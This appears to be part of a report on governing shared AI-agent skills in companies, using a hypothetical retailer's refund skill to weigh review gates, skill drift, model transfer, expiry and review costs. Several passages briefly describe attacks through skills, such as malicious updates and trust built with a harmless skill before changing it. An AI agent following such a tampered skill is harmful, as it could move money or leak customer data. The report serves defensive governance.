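The effect of removing the admission check probably depends most on the quality of the drafts. HASP's unfiltered drafts lowered performance by 23 points, so almost any filter would have helped. At SF Express, by contrast, a model proposed narrow corrections after comparing the agent's errors with the right answers. When most drafts are sound, a gate has few bad ones to catch, and each good draft it wrongly rejects is a loss. A company can estimate the quality of its agents' drafts by testing a few dozen before deciding how strict to make the gate.

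How far an error spreads also depends on whether new skills build on old ones. In the Tencent experiment, the system used earlier skills as reference when writing each round's new ones, so one error could end up in several files. At SF Express, every change went into one set of rules, so correcting a bad rule corrected it everywhere. FlowEvo kept about one template for each kind of task, which left few places for an error to spread. Deleting or repairing a skill works well at SF Express and in FlowEvo, but badly in the Tencent experiment.

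Correcting a skill after admission also requires someone to notice the problem. SF Express's auditors still review every case, and five similar errors trigger a revision. But the auditors see the agent's recommendation before they decide, and Zha and colleagues worry that this makes them agree with it too often. FlowEvo gets a clear success or failure after each task. The retailer has neither case-by-case review nor a clear outcome for its VAT notes, which an accountant may not see for months. A check before admission may be the only one that catches an error in those notes in time.

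Task length is a less convincing explanation. Shang and colleagues argue that errors build up over many steps, which would explain both the losses they found on hard tasks and the unchecked library's gains on single commands. But FlowEvo's tasks could take up to 50 steps, and the unchecked library outperformed the checked one on hard tasks with two of the three models in the SkillsVote study.

All of these are benchmark libraries except SF Express's, which is a single set of rules tested on past cases, and none is an organization's shared library. In each study, the researchers could look up whether a task had succeeded, and the checks they removed were automatic, so the results provide little evidence about whether a person should approve a skill. One agent or one small group of models also wrote and used everything, so no skill passed from people who understood it to colleagues who didn't.

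Some of the differences favor a company. When an agent opens SKILL.md files only as needed, an unused bad skill takes up little of its prompt. A new draft can also copy errors only from the few skills that were loaded when the agent wrote it. But a company's library has no rounds and no fixed set of 50 tasks, so a decline like the one at Tencent could go on for months without anyone noticing. The retailer could detect one by saving a copy of its library every month and testing an old copy and the current one on the same past requests. If the old copy does better, the retailer can restore it while someone looks for the cause.

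## Whether an approval still holds after the skill, the model or the setting changes

An approval covers one version of a skill, run by one model in one setting, and any of these can change the day after the skill passes. Similarly, restoring last month's copy of a library brings back the instructions, but not the tools, policies and models that agents used with them at the time.

### Edits by the author

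If an organization requires review, Claude keeps everyone on the approved version of a published skill until a reviewer approves the next one, then updates everyone automatically. If the author instead shared the skill directly with colleagues or a group, each saved edit reaches them the next time they use it.

Suppose a colleague in Ohio gets the refund skill directly from the Dublin worker, reads every line and turns it on. A week later, the Dublin worker adds a step. The Ohio agent follows that step on its next refund, although nobody in Ohio has read it. The company's audit log shows that the worker shared the skill but not its contents, so an administrator couldn't use the log to find out which instructions the Ohio agent had followed.

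Immediate updates are better when the edit is a correction. If the Dublin worker limits the VAT step to European orders, the Ohio colleague gets the fix at the next refund. If edits must be reviewed first, everyone keeps filing the wrong VAT notes until someone approves the fix, so reviewers should handle corrections first.

A new version of a skill shouldn't inherit the old version's record, because every reading, test and successful use was evidence about the old text. If the refund skill has completed 35 refunds without a problem and its author then adds a step that emails the customer, none of those refunds tested that step. Inherited trust also helps attackers, who can build a good record with a harmless skill and then change it.

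In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) tested a check that compares each update with the version before it. The check flags new permissions, new tools, unapproved code libraries, a change of publisher and instructions that differ a lot from the old ones. They ran it on 100 malicious updates and 100 harmless rewrites of real skills. A skill library without the check would have accepted all the malicious updates. The check caught every one at both a strict and a looser setting, but it also flagged 37 of the harmless rewrites at the strict setting and five at the looser one.

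The looser setting may do worse on subtler changes. It flags new instructions that score below 0.70 for similarity to the old ones, and the 20 malicious updates that relied on altered instructions all scored 0.46 or less. Deleting "for European orders only" from the refund skill would probably leave the score close to 1, so a reviewer still needs to see which lines changed.

But starting from scratch after every spelling correction would waste good evidence. A company can run the old version's test tasks on the new version, which is much quicker than waiting for another 35 refunds. A hash like the one OpenClaw used for its proposals shows that the text has changed, but not whether the change matters.

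### Changes outside the skill

A skill can also go wrong without being edited. Jiang and colleagues reported in February 2026 that changes in tools, data formats and surrounding workflows can cause this, and that few systems tried to detect such changes before they caused failures. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) described a June demonstration showing that approving a file does not cover content an agent fetches later. A company can reduce that risk by copying reference material into the skill's folder, so that the agent uses the same text the reviewer read, but the copy will go out of date if the original changes.

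In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for outdated dependencies in 49 real skills for software work. Before running their monitor, SkillGuard, they identified 22 skills that were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed 10. It also flagged two others, which a closer look showed were out of date too.

SkillGuard separates what a skill relies on from what it only mentions. For example, the refund skill relies on version 2 of the accounting system's interface if it calls that version, while a link to the vendor's manual in a comment is only a mention. A simpler monitor that checked both kinds of value raised false alarms 40% of the time, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing needed fixing. But SkillGuard checks skills against public sources, such as web addresses and software package registries, so it would have nothing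 to compare with a retailer's internal refund policy.

Once someone notices a change, they still have to find every line of the skill that it affects. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task with 105 new releases of 57 software projects. Each agent received a set of skills written for the old release, along with the exact changes in the new one. Half of the sets had at least 92 outdated lines. An outdated skill still loads normally and produces no warning, which the paper calls silent staleness.

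They scored the agents with a measure called F1, which falls if an agent misses outdated lines or changes lines it should have left alone:

F1 = 2 × (outdated lines changed) ÷ (all outdated lines + all lines changed)

The six models scored between 29.9% (MiniMax M2.5) and 69.7% (Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but only 55.7% of the lines it changed were outdated. MiniMax M2.5 made fewer unnecessary changes but left more than three quarters of the outdated lines in place. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to change raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

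Duan and colleagues chose releases that had made skills outdated, so their results don't show how often that happens. They also didn't test whether the updated skills worked. Newer models would probably score higher, but a company that lets an agent update its skills after a policy change should still have someone compare the updated skills with the new policy.

### A different model

Companies switch models because a new one is cheaper or better, or because a vendor withdraws the old one. Colleagues who share a skill may also use different models at the same time. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues took published skills that helped a strong model and gave them unchanged to weaker ones. The table shows pass rates without and with the skills for three OpenAI models.

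| Tasks | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets | 59.0% → 67.5% | 48.0% → 39.5% | 15.5% → 25.5% |
| Questions about US Treasury documents | 52.9% → 57.1% | 21.4% → 14.3% | 17.1% → 8.6% |
| Data analysis | 82.0% → 86.0% | 77.3% → 81.3% | 74.7% → 68.7% |

Two small Qwen models also did worse with the skills, so the weaker models did worse in six of the eight combinations of model and task. With the spreadsheet skill, which came from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 solved 17 more of the 200 tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 17 fewer. Some of the other differences could be due to chance, particularly on the Treasury documents, which had only 70 questions.

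Lan and colleagues think a strong model supplies steps that a skill leaves out, such as reopening a spreadsheet to check the result. The refund skill tells the agent to file a credit note and then issue the refund. A strong model might check that the accounting system had accepted the note before issuing the refund, but a weaker one might not. When they wrote the missing steps into the skills, all eight combinations did better than with no skill. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet score also rose, from 67.5% to 76.5%, with a version written for GPT-4.1 mini.

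A skill can also help a weaker model and hinder a stronger one. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, a skill drawn from Qwen3.5-9B's spreadsheet work lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points, although it had apparently raised Qwen3.5-9B's own score by about three. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. A skill drawn from GPT-5.4's work raised the scores of all six models tested by 1.8 to 9.5 points.

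A weaker model's skills can greatly improve a stronger model's results. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that skills from the small model Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 33.0% to 67.5% on a mathematics benchmark. The paper suggests that general procedures transfer well between models, while workarounds for one model's habits can do harm. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills based on several models' work scored 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on one model's work. A company whose employees use several models could therefore base its skills on work from all of them.

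Skills written by a strong model can also help cheaper models overall, as they did in Zep's benchmarks. A better model may need a skill less, as GPT-5.5 did with SkillsVote's frozen library. A company can't predict what a skill will do just from knowing which model is stronger, so it has to test the skill on the new model.

### Different users

The same problem arises when a skill moves between teams that use the same model. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* describes a PDF skill that the researchers improved separately for two job roles. The two versions raised performance in their own roles by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but each lowered performance in the other role. GRASP's skills could also lower scores on types of tasks left out of training.

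An approval should record which staff it covers. If a Dublin reviewer approved a refund skill for European support staff, giving it to staff in Ohio requires a new decision, even if the file hasn't changed.

### Pinning, retesting, rescanning and expiry

Pinning a skill makes agents load one exact version of it. This prevents unreviewed edits from reaching them, but the skill can still go out of date, and any fault in the pinned version stays until someone replaces that version.

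An approval can also cover more than the file. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes pinning the conditions under which a skill may run. The system would check them again when the work starts, along with the version of the data and the rules for using it. The prototypes gave the expected answer in every synthetic case, which shows that the checks work as designed, but a company would still have to list the right conditions.

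The best response to a new model is to retest the skill. The company should run the new model both with and without the skill, because the old model's results are an outdated baseline. Retesting misses any kind of work not covered by the test tasks. The expected answers can also go out of date, in which case an outdated skill passes and a corrected one fails.

Scheduled rescans look for changes between tests. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace of skills for using websites through their internal interfaces. Every six hours, the software sends read-only requests to each interface. If a field has disappeared or changed type, the software marks that interface for another check. The marketplace ranks less reliable skills lower in search results and hides those with confirmed failures until they pass again. A rule for automatically demoting skills after repeated failures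 was still unfinished when the paper was written.

Rescans of this kind could show the retailer that a field had disappeared from its order records. They couldn't test whether a refund goes through, because that requires more than reading data. They would also miss a new rule that didn't change the records' format.

An expiry date makes an approval lapse unless someone renews it, so it can catch changes that nobody thought to monitor. But an outdated skill can stay in use for a long time before then. If approvals last six months and a change is equally likely at any point, the average delay is three months. Expiry also removes good skills whose owners forget to renew them, and renewal catches nothing if the owner doesn't reread the skill. Expiry dates work best for changes with a known date, such as a tax rule that ends in December.

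### SkillOps and retirement

Retirement permanently removes a skill from use, usually because agents rarely load it or it keeps failing. In *SkillOps*, Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) tested retirement as part of a program that maintains a whole library. The program merges duplicates, restores missing files from matching copies, adds checks on results, and converts one skill's output into the form another skill needs. It retires a skill only if agents seldom use it successfully and the library has a duplicate of it.

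Song and colleagues gave seven kinds of agent a library of 200 skills before and after maintenance. Each agent used GPT-4o mini and planned 185 household tasks with each of three versions of the library.

| How the agent chose skills | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and text similarity | 38.2% | 41.1% | 2.90 |
| Own choice, with repairs during the task | 41.3% | 43.8% | 2.46 |
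| Text similarity only | 32.3% | 33.4% | 1.12 |
| Keywords only | 41.8% | 42.8% | 1.00 |
| Links between skills | 42.8% | 43.6% | 0.80 |
| Ranking by a language model | 49.8% | 50.3% | 0.50 |
| No selection, whole library in the prompt | 11.9% | 11.9% | 0.00 |

Maintenance did not help the agent that had the whole library in its prompt, and it barely helped the one whose language model ranked the skills. With 555 attempts per agent, a gain of 0.50 points is about three tasks, and the largest gain is only 16 tasks. The agent that repairs skills for itself had the second-largest gain, although Song and colleagues conclude that maintenance may conflict with such agents.

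The test may also have given the program little to fix. One part of the paper describes the 200-skill library as containing only curated skills, but another describes 15% of the smallest library as damaged. Song and colleagues deliberately damaged some of the skills in the larger libraries, so none of them had aged through years of real use.

SkillOps also includes its own agent, which passed 79.5% of the tasks. Its success rate fell to 71.9% without library maintenance and to 15.7% without its task-planning method, so most of its performance came from planning. In a further check on one library, the best rival also reached 79.5% when given the same structured details about each task.

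One maintenance pass over 2,000 skills cost less than a cent, but the program uses only the library and its usage logs. It can find two copies of a refund skill but can't detect that the refund policy has changed.

### The refund skill after a policy change

Suppose the refund skill now applies its VAT step only to European orders and sends refunds above €500 to a manager. An owner approved it on January 10 for six months. On March 1, the retailer lowers the €500 limit to €200. The accounting system still accepts a €300 refund that hasn't gone to a manager, so the agents keep paying such refunds and no error appears.

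Most of the remedies would miss this. A pin would keep the €500 limit in place, and a rescan would find the same fields in the order records. If the retailer switched models in April, the old tests would still pass a skill that paid a €300 refund immediately, because that used to be correct. The approval would lapse on July 10, after more than four months of refunds that a manager should have seen. SkillOps wouldn't retire a skill that agents use successfully every day, and each payment would improve its record.

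The finance team is best placed to prevent the problem because it knows about the change in advance. The retailer could handle it this way:

1. In February, the finance team searches the library for every skill that mentions refunds or the €500 limit, including any that agents wrote with the refund skill loaded.
2. It corrects the expected answers in the tests before anyone edits a skill.
3. An agent drafts the new version, and the skill's owner compares the changed lines with the new policy.
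4. The retailer runs the tests on every model that its support staff use.
5. A reviewer approves the new version on March 1, and not earlier, because Claude updates everyone as soon as a version is approved. If the new version isn't ready, an owner can set the skill to "Not available" in the meantime.

The retailer could also keep the limit in a file that the finance team controls and have the skill look it up. The next change would then need one edit instead of a search. The skill's approval wouldn't cover the file's contents, so the finance team would need its own check on who can change the file.

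These steps miss copies that employees shared directly with each other. Administrators can't read those copies in Claude's inventory, so the finance team would have to ask each author to change the limit. Once an author did, the colleagues they had shared the skill with would get the new limit at their next refund.

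## What review and delay cost, and when they repay it

Changing the €500 limit in the refund skill takes a search by the finance team, a round of tests and a reviewer's time. A company with hundreds of skills can't put that much work into every one, and for many skills it shouldn't. A gate prevents some bad uses, but it also takes up reviewers' time, makes colleagues wait for good skills, blocks some of them, and gives people a reason to pass files around outside the system.

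### A break-even rule

A gate pays for itself when:

(share of submissions with a defect) × (share of those it catches) × (uses before the defect would be noticed anyway) × (loss per use) > cost per submission

The following numbers are assumptions, not measurements:

- One submission in ten has a defect.
- The reviewer catches half of the defective ones.
- Without a review, each colleague would use a defective skill four times before noticing.
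- Each bad use wastes ten minutes.
- A review takes 30 minutes.

An average review then saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 2 minutes per colleague.

| Colleagues who use the skill | Expected saving | Cost of the review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 100 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 500 | 1,000 minutes | 30 minutes |

With these numbers, a team of three loses 24 minutes on each review, while a company of 500 gains about 16 hours. Anthropic's course lesson similarly recommends fully open sharing for small or high-trust organizations, where formal review would only slow people down.

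The most doubtful assumption is that each person has four bad uses. If the first colleague to notice a fault reports it and an owner withdraws the skill within a day, 500 people who each use it once a day would have about 500 bad uses instead of 2,000. The review would then save 250 minutes, still well above the time it takes.

Review saves more time when faults would otherwise go unnoticed. An Ohio worker who issues five refunds a week would file 65 wrong VAT notes before an accountant found them at the end of the quarter. If each took ten minutes to correct, a review would save an average of 32.5 minutes per submission, enough to make up for the time it takes even if only one colleague used the skill.

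### Skills that move money

The loss per use matters as much as the number of users. Suppose staff time costs €60 an hour, so a half-hour review costs €30 and a ten-minute mistake costs €10. The table shows the expected saving from a review, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Loss per bad use | 3 colleagues | 15 colleagues | 500 colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 (ten minutes of work) | €6 | €30 | €1,000 |
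| €80 (a duplicate refund) | €48 | €240 | €8,000 |
| €500 (a large refund to the wrong person) | €300 | €1,500 | €50,000 |

If three colleagues will use a skill, reviewing it breaks even when each bad use loses €50. The retailer should therefore have someone read the refund skill even if only three people in Dublin will use it, but it can skip the review for a meeting-summary skill with the same three users.

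Malicious skills are rarer but can do far more damage. Chalef and colleagues cite a count of 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. At that rate, a €30 review that caught half of them would pay for itself only if the average malicious skill would otherwise cost the company more than about €37,600. A stolen customer list could easily cost that much. But a scan takes a minute or two and no reviewer's time, so the case for having a person read every skill rests mostly on ordinary errors.

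### Waiting and wrong refusals

Review takes half an hour of the reviewer's time and also delays the use of good skills. Suppose a good skill saves each colleague one minute per working day. Since nine submissions in ten are good, each working day in the queue loses an average of 0.9 minutes per colleague. The review saves two minutes per colleague, so a wait of just over two working days cancels the benefit.

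| Time in the queue | Net result for 500 colleagues |
|---|---|
| None | 970 minutes gained |
| 2 working days | 70 minutes gained |
| 5 working days | 1,280 minutes lost |

Costlier mistakes justify a longer wait, but a larger audience doesn't, because the saving from review and the cost of waiting both grow with the number of users. If a bad use of the refund skill costs €80, the review saves €16 per colleague and each working day of waiting costs €0.90 per colleague, so a large team could wait more than three weeks before the delay cost more than the review saved. Waiting probably costs less than this, because colleagues rarely all start using a new skill on its first day.

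Refusing good skills can lose more time than the review or the wait. If colleagues would use a good skill for 100 working days, and the reviewer wrongly refuses one good skill in 20, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 minutes per colleague, more than twice what the review saves. A reviewer who finds a fault should therefore ask for a correction whenever possible, and review the corrected version quickly.

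In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), experts rated 75 skills for medical research and agreed to reject 16% and limit another 41% to beta use. If 16% of submissions were defective, the review in the example would break even at about ten colleagues instead of 15. But the experts disagreed enough to need adjudication on 64% of the skills, so a single reviewer would probably refuse some skills that another would accept.

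### Queues

No organization seems to have published how long its employees' skills wait for review or what share its reviewers refuse. The closest figure comes from SkillsBench, where Li and colleagues accepted 22% of submissions, but the submissions were benchmark tasks that had to meet the benchmark's own rules.

Anthropic's *How Brainlabs gave 1k+ marketers at its media agency an AI coworker* reports that employees at Brainlabs, a company of about 1,000 people, wrote roughly 400 skills in four weeks. Each skill has an owner who approves changes before they go live. After "over-enthusiastic agent creation" made earlier versions of the library unwieldy, Brainlabs also built a skill that checks the others for duplicates and wordy instructions.

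Reviewing 100 new skills a week at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours, more than one person's full-time job. Anthropic's *Scaling workflows with Claude Cowork at your organization* recommends one "champion" for every 25 to 50 users. Champions are enthusiastic colleagues who build skills for a department and promote the best ones. A company of 1,000 would have 20 to 40 of them, and each would spend between 75 minutes and two and a half hours a week on reviews. That is manageable, although champions also run workshops and have their own jobs.

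Reviewing only the skills that spread would take much less time. Suppose 350 of 400 skills never reach more than three colleagues and the other 50 each reach 500. Under the original assumptions, reviewing the 350 takes 175 hours and saves 35, while reviewing the 50 takes 25 hours and saves more than 800.

The best evidence on what happens when submissions outgrow reviewers comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

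| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month and approved about twice as many others without comment. More submissions therefore didn't produce more careful reading. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but if the reviewer only glanced at it, the gate added delay and caught nothing.

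Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Perhaps the missing reviews would have caught little, or reversals are too crude a measure. He and colleagues warn that many defects and incidents don't lead to a reversal. This result therefore doesn't show that the company could do without review.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the extra load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

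### Going around the gate

People bypass the official process when they find it slow. In an interview that GitLab quotes, co-founder Sid Sijbrandij was asked about the challenges of running an all-remote company and said the biggest problem was that GitLab didn't work "handbook first". Sijbrandij explained that employees prefer to announce a change by Slack or email because changing the handbook means finding the right page and going through a technical process and "a review or two".

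Skills are easy to pass around without review. Origin, a software vendor, describes them traveling through Slack, screenshots and shared file links, but gives no figures. If three in ten defective skills spread this way, a reviewer who catches half of the defective skills submitted will catch only 35% of the total. A colleague who received the file by email also won't get later corrections.

Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, treats these "shadow installs" as a sign that a company needs a private registry and software that finds skills on employees' machines. For a single team with fewer than ten skills, Trent thinks a shared repository, a list of skills and a checklist are enough.

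Software can find the copies, but the company should also ask why people made them. If the Dublin worker emailed the refund skill to Ohio because the review queue was two weeks long, a stricter rule would give the next person more reason to do the same.

### What research on software approvals found

The closest field evidence on approval gates comes from DORA, a long-running research program on how companies build and release software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near technology about their approval processes and four outcomes: how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from failures, and how many changes fail.

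DORA found that respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if their company required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases, which leads companies to release larger, riskier batches less often.

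The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by three of the researchers behind the program, found that outside approval slowed delivery and recovery and had no correlation with the failure rate, according to a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. That passage is clearer than a sentence in the report that could be read as meaning that earlier research had linked heavy approval processes to fewer failures.

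The evidence behind the figure of 2.6 is weaker than it appears. The survey questioned people once and relied on their own reports. DORA found respondents through mailing lists, social media and its contacts, so the sample probably leans toward companies that already knew DORA's methods. In addition, two of the four outcomes measure speed, so an approval process that takes weeks will push a company toward the lowest group even if it prevents every failure.

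Failed releases could also be a cause of approval boards rather than a result. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after releases go wrong. If the companies that adopt boards already had more failures, comparing failure rates could hide a real benefit of the boards.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change, with automated tests and monitoring to catch errors early. This still meets the common regulatory rule that nobody approves their own change. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so even a company that keeps its gate should tell authors what the steps are and how long they take.

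Several of these findings probably apply to skills. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects, and an IT administrator approving a refund procedure has the same problem. Slow approval could also lead to larger batches. An author who expects a two-week wait may save up ten edits to a skill and submit them together, which makes them harder to review.

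But software teams have protections that most skill libraries lack. They can run automated tests, and a failed release often causes an outage that someone notices within minutes. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and needs a fix, and by that definition a skill that files unnecessary VAT notes might not count as a failure for months. The reviewer may also be the first person to read an agent-written skill, whereas in 2019 a person had usually written the code. These differences make a reviewer more valuable for skills than for ordinary code, provided the reviewer knows the work.

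The survey also predates AI coding tools. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI increases how much software teams deliver but often makes delivery less stable. If skills follow the same pattern, companies will receive more submissions and have more reason to check them.

### Approving low-risk skills in advance

IT departments have long spared routine work from repeated approval by treating it as a "standard change", a low-risk, well-understood type of change that the organization approves once. Anyone authorized to make the change can then follow the documented steps without asking each time. Installing a routine software update is a typical example.

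DORA gives a related reason for separating changes by risk. When every change goes through the same process, reviewers have less attention left for the ones that need it.

A new skill isn't a standard change in the strict sense, because nobody has carried out its steps many times before. Instead of approving steps in advance, the retailer would have to approve limits on what a skill can do. It could let skills into the library without a reviewer if they only read and format text, don't use customer data, and can't send messages, make payments or delete anything. Software should enforce those limits, because a skill described as handling only meeting notes can still contain a script that does something else.

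At Nexthink, a software company, an automated review takes about a minute and scores each skill out of 100, according to the company's *How to Submit a Skill to Claude*. A skill skips human review if it scores above 90 and doesn't involve a "Crown Jewel", the company's term for critical systems such as those for finance and employee data. Other skills that pass the automated check go to the security team, and how long they wait "depends on team availability".

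At Nexthink, a person would review the refund skill because it uses a financial system. But that reviewer would be a security specialist and might well miss the VAT error.

Even low-risk skills have to wait at Nexthink, because the IT team uploads every approved skill to Claude by hand. Updates also wait, because an administrator has to confirm each new version before it goes through the whole process again. Correcting a typo can therefore take as many steps as adding a new skill. A company could save time by approving small corrections in advance, as long as someone can see exactly which lines changed.

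### Where a gate adds only friction

A skill that only its author can load usually doesn't need a gate. Under the original assumptions, a 30-minute review would save that one person two minutes. The author also knows the task and can fix the skill immediately. GitLab leaves private use ungated because it wants employees to experiment. But a private skill can still affect other people, as the Dublin worker's refund skill does when it pays customers. The break-even loss for a single user is €150 per bad use, so a skill that could pay out more than that needs some check. Requiring the worker to approve each payment would be simpler than reviewing the file.

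A second reviewer with the same knowledge as the first also adds little. A second Dublin worker would probably miss the VAT error too, and so spend another 30 minutes without finding anything new. A reader from Ohio is much more likely to catch half of the defects the first reviewer missed. That would save one minute per colleague, so the extra reading would break even at 30 colleagues.

The same applies to automated checks. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) scored 145 real skills with a structural check and with a language model as judge. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.14. Each check measured something the other mostly missed, so running both makes more sense than running either one twice.

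Reviewers also waste time checking what a test has already measured. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* describes running an agent with and without a skill to see whether it finds the skill, follows the steps and uses the right tools. Scanning a document can't measure any of these. If the retailer has already replayed a hundred refunds and the skill loaded every time it should have, a reviewer who studies the description to predict when it will load is repeating work with a less reliable method. The reviewer should see the test results and spend the half hour looking for gaps in the test, such as a lack of American refunds.

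A fixed wait catches nothing if nobody uses, reads or tests the skill during it, unless outsiders are examining the same files. If the retailer held an average submission back from 500 colleagues for a week, they would lose about 37 hours in total under the assumptions above. If ten of them used the skill during that week, the retailer would have about 50 uses to learn from before the other 490 could load it.
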